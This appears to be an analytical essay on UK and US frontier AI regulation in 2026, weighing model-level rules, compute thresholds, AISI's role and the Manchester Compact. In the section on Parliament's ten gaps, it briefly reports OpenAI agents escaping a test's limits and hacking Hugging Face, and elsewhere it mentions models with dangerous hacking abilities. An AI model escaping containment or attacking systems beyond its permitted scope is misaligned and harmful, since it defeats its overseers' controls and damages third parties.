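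Congress has several competing proposals. One is a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which a safety group criticised as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Restrepo (2026) writes in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that a separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. The toughest proposal is a draft from Senate negotiators, which would put a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

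Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January. Athena Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is now possible.

The UK is putting international agreement first. It holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would have developers be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. These aims are sensible, and some are already law in California.

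Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a domestic version on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. He was worried about losing access to frontier models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that the problem is "not as easy" as passing a law. The EU and California are not countries, but each has passed laws that bind frontier developers without waiting for a global deal. Neither goes as far as the testing duty that Reynolds rejected, but he could pursue other kinds of law.

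The UK's approach to most uses of AI is still between those of the EU and the US. It is closer to the EU's than it seems because the EU's heaviest rules on uses do not apply yet. The UK is also still a leader in testing. According to Constantin, AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. On binding rules for frontier developers, the UK is now behind both the EU and California, and it would fall behind the US federal government too if Congress passed the Senate draft.

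## July 2025 to December 2026: the case for adding rules on the models themselves

Ritchie and colleagues would keep the UK's existing approach and add to it. How much they would add depends on the problem.

For discrimination, the authors want to update existing equality law. A lending tool may rely on a pattern that correlates with ethnicity, and they worry that discriminatory intent is harder to prove when a machine makes the decision. That is less of a problem than it sounds, because a claim of indirect discrimination under the Equality Act does not require intent. It is harder to say whether the developer or the firm using the tool is liable. The Trades Union Congress also fears that workers could be blamed for systems they could not control. The authors would clarify liability in general and add specific rules for areas such as hiring and firing.

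Sexual deepfakes are also partly a problem with the models themselves, a point the 2025 report largely misses. In early 2025 it was already a crime to share one but not to make one, so the obvious way to extend existing law was to add a new offence. But that offence punishes the person who makes the picture, not the company whose model will make it for anyone who asks. In his 2026 essay, Ritchie mentions the "nudification scandal" earlier that year, in which people used Grok to make fake nude images.

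AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, need a rule that applies across all sectors. UK law often judges people by what they knew or intended. Suppose someone tells an agent to find out a competitor's prices, and it breaks into the competitor's computers. The user did not intend the break-in and may not know about it, and nobody can prosecute the agent. The authors would rather set general principles for criminal liability than amend the Computer Misuse Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other laws one by one. They also suggest requiring human approval for certain actions and some form of identification for agents that make phone calls or trade.

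The authors propose a new regulator only to address the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, and they do not want model-level rules for every dangerous model. For AI tools that help scientists design proteins or study viruses, they think governments might do better to start with risk assessments and voluntary guidelines, and they suggest stricter controls on ordering custom DNA.

### Why regulate the model

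The paper's main argument is that developers know more about their models than users do, and can do more about them. A developer can adjust the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, while a hospital that only buys access can do neither. The Joint Committee on Human Rights later adopted the same principle, that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm.

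They also argue, more speculatively, that many services may come to depend on a few models, just as the bank, hospital and shop chatbots all depend on one. They compare such models to the largest banks, which the state regulates directly for similar reasons.

In July 2025 the evidence of danger was fairly modest. Studies suggested that models at the level of GPT-4 could slightly help a lay person, but not an expert, carry out a biological attack. OpenAI rated its later models o1 and o3 "medium risk" for such weapons, meaning they could give meaningful help to people who were already experts. The authors relied partly on the trend in computing power. By their calculation, the amount used to train the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024.

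Many industries have rules on both a product and its use, and the paper cites them in response to the common objection that governments should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology alone. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, doctors have to prescribe it appropriately, and patients may not resell it. Aircraft manufacturers have to meet design standards, airlines have to maintain the planes, and pilots have to fly them competently.

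The comparison with medicines is a good argument that the UK need not choose between the two kinds of rule, but it is less help in deciding what the rules on models should be. A medicine has a stated purpose, so a trial can test whether it works and what side effects it has. Nobody has an equivalent trial for a model that can do thousands of things.

### The duties and the regulator

The safety duty is the most important and the vaguest of the three duties the authors propose for frontier developers. It forbids "intolerable" risks, but the authors do not define the word.

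Such rules would build on the promises that developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI were among those that agreed to write and follow safety frameworks meant to keep the risks from their frontier models tolerable. A law could stop a company from abandoning its framework when it became inconvenient. But a regulator would also have to judge whether each framework was good enough, because if it could only enforce what companies had written, the most careful company would face the strictest rules.

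The new regulator would need technical expertise and supervisory and enforcement powers. AISI would stay separate and advise it, because companies might be less willing to work with AISI if it could punish them. ControlAI, a campaign group, would instead make AISI the regulator. That would put the powers where the expertise already is and avoid two public bodies competing for the same small pool of experts. Keeping AISI separate is more likely to preserve its access to models, which matters more while that access is voluntary.

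Some politicians oppose any single AI regulator. Lord Harper, a Conservative who was a minister when the government adopted the cross-sector principles, told the Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply those principles and balance them against their own duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ritchie and colleagues would agree with him about most uses of AI.

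### Which models the law would cover

The authors would start with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. They suggest either a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, or a moving one that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest.

If the largest model used 5 × 10^26 operations, the moving threshold would be 5 × 10^25. It would cover a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, which the fixed threshold would not. Once the largest model passed 10^27, the moving threshold would rise above 10^26 and become the more lenient of the two.

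A fixed threshold covers more and more models as computing gets cheaper, eventually including quite ordinary ones. A moving threshold limits how many models are covered, but a model that is just as dangerous as before can fall outside the law merely because another company has trained a bigger one.

Training compute is also a poor measure of how much a model gains from spending longer on its answers. The authors accept this, and suggest also considering a model's training data, its number of users and any dangerous capabilities. The law is aimed at capabilities, but a regulator can't know about them until somebody has tested the model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, which makes it a useful first filter.

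### Growth and the size of the British market

The authors take more seriously the economic objection that, if frontier AI is so important to growth, the government shouldn't burden the companies that develop it. They reply that the rules can be light, and that most of the economic value will probably go to the people and firms that use AI. Growth therefore depends more on adoption than on making things easy for developers.

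They are probably right about who gains, but British firms can only adopt models that are available in Britain. If a rule delays a model's release, its users lose out, and by the same reasoning those users have the most to lose.

A company might also leave the UK market rather than comply with its rules. The paper acknowledges that the EU, with its larger market, has a better chance of influencing companies' behaviour worldwide. It proposes aligning UK law with the Seoul commitments and the EU's requirements, so that companies would have little extra to do. That proposal has become more convincing since the EU's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. But the closer the UK stays to what companies already do, the less its law adds. A British regulator with enforcement powers would still be worth having, but any duty that went well beyond the EU's would bring back the risk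 of companies leaving.

There is some evidence on the size of that risk. According to Elle Smith, GovAI researchers found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. She blames regulatory friction and uses the figures to argue against new powers. But the figures could equally reassure supporters of a law, since 89% of releases reached the EU without delay and the UK's 7% arose without any frontier AI law. However, a simple count gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model, and losing early access to one model that is very good at finding security flaws could matter more than a dozen other delays.

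### What Ritchie added in 2026

In his mid-2026 essay, Ritchie concedes that point-of-use regulation can achieve the government's aims for many everyday uses of AI. But he thinks it is often inefficient, which is a new argument for model-level rules.

Ritchie's example is resistance to jailbreaks. The government can ask a few frontier developers once to make their models more resistant, or ask thousands of intermediaries that lack the expertise and means to do it. This argument is convincing for flaws in the model itself, but less so when a firm adds its own data, instructions and tools, because the firm may create a new flaw that the developer never saw. Ritchie also claims that a model regulator could reduce the overall burden of regulation, but he does not name any existing rules that it would make unnecessary. Unless some were removed, firms would face an extra layer of regulation.

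He also goes further than the 2025 report, calling for mandatory testing before release and suggesting that some models might need to be blocked from being built. He says the 2024 case for regulation relied heavily on hypothetical future capabilities, and that those capabilities now exist. His main evidence is two episodes involving Anthropic.

In Ritchie's account, Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release because of its hacking abilities. The model had found thousands of new security vulnerabilities, and the Chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event. After discussions with companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give chosen businesses early access to strengthen their defences. AISI could examine the model, but the British government had no formal say in who else got it. Britain also had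 no say when the US government later blocked non-Americans from using another Anthropic model, Fable, after its release.

Ritchie calls this a failure of British sovereignty. He is right that foreign companies and governments made decisions that affected Britain, but his regulator may not have changed them. It could have set conditions for selling Mythos in the UK, but it could not easily have forced Anthropic to give the model to British hospitals or banks, and it could not have overruled the US government on Fable. The episodes are better evidence of Britain's dependence on American AI than of what a British law could achieve. Mythos also offers some support for relying on voluntary restraint, since Anthropic held the model back without a British law requiring it, although other companies might not do the same.

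Ritchie makes a stronger case against relying on AISI. He compares it to a fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits. He also thinks companies may cooperate less as models become more dangerous. Companies now get a useful free service from AISI, but if it warns a company about a new risk and the company does nothing, the warning could later help someone sue the company for negligence. A voluntary system might then fail when the government most needed it.

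To reassure companies, Ritchie would strictly limit what AISI could share with the new regulator. He points out that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to the CMA or Ofcom. These limits are in tension with the 2025 proposal, in which AISI would inform the regulator's work. If AISI found that a model could help make a biological weapon, it is hard to see why it should not tell the regulator, the only body able to act. If AISI could not share the finding, the regulator would need its own testers or a legal right to the developer's test results.

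Another gap in his argument concerns what one country can do. He admits that banning an American model in Britain would not keep out a virus made with it, but adds that unrestricted access might not help much either, because it is easier to make a deadly virus than to stop one. National rules work better, he says, against harms such as a chatbot that starts sexual conversations with children, because Britain can refuse to allow that product. This is sensible, but it means that a British law on its own would be least effective against the catastrophic risks that make frontier regulation seem so urgent.

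Ritchie also thinks regulation would be popular. He cites polls in which 89% of the British public wanted an independent AI regulator and 85% thought the UK needed stronger laws on AI. Such polls show broad support, but they are weak evidence that people would accept losing a model they use or change their vote over regulation. He predicts that every year until 2029 an AI incident will get more public attention than Mythos did, such as a hack of a major public institution that would have been impossible without AI. In November 2026 attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Prime Minister's Office said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it. The attack resembles Ritchie's example, although the investigation was still under way.

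### Parliament's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed with much of this in its report of 18 November 2026. Several of the ten gaps it identified match the authors' concerns, including the lack of any requirement for safety evidence before release. The first gap is missing definitions of acceptable harm, and the authors can fairly be criticised for something similar, because they don't define "intolerable risks".

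The authors also do not mention protecting whistleblowers at frontier companies. Their proposed duty to prevent theft would not cover a developer that gives its model away. The committee was worried about this because Chinese companies increasingly publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

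The committee wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted legislation, digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. This is broader than the authors' proposal and would be harder to draft, because a duty to prevent harm could cover almost anything a user does with a model unless Parliament set clear limits.

The committee also wanted controls on what developers do with models before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee. A rule that applied only at release would have applied too late. The proposed safety duty would cover such an incident because it applies to development as well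 as deployment. Onwurah asked ministers in September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. By 4 December she was calling for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten internet encryption, as Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reports.

### A clause in the cyber security bill

The government may be closer to regulating models than its speeches suggest. On 19 October it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a fairly modest measure to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them recurring. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

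Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as a power over developers anywhere in the world. She says a developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill and face sanctions if it refused an inspection or test. Both accounts can be right, because a power to investigate incidents is of little use if foreign developers can ignore it. Much would depend on the secondary legislation. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause too late for Parliament to have much chance to examine it, which is a fair objection given how far the power could potentially reach.

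The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even on Smith's reading, the clause would cover only part of what Ritchie wants. It might let ministers test a model that helps run the power grid, but it would be poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that harms children.

### Why ministers prefer an international agreement

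In April 2026, an MP or peer asked the government about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AI has many uses, so the government favours regulating the "vast majority" of systems at the point of use. That is a good reason to leave most AI to existing regulators, but the question was about the few systems with such capabilities. In July, when peers asked about AI legislation, a minister pointed to AISI and a forthcoming "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

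By the end of November, Burnham sounded much more worried when he gave evidence to MPs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that even some people at the AI companies had told him governments needed to intervene.

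Burnham's answer was the Manchester Compact. He told MPs that the independent experts who check developers' work might sit inside the companies. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told him that the principles behind the compact echoed the committee's report. The main difference is that the committee wants much of this in UK law. An international agreement has the advantage that it could cover the American and Chinese developers that matter most. But Britain's presidency runs through 2027, and Burnham himself says the decisive choices are coming very soon.

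Reynolds's fear of losing access to frontier models is the clearest argument against the UK acting alone. He added that having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator.

Reynolds is right to worry about access, but the Fable episode, as Ritchie describes it, shows that Britain can lose access to a model without passing any law. Ritchie thinks national rules would give Britain more to bargain with, although he has no direct evidence that American companies or officials would respond that way. Byrne says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The safest duties to start with would be those that developers already have in the EU or California, such as reporting serious incidents, because they would give companies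 little new reason to leave.
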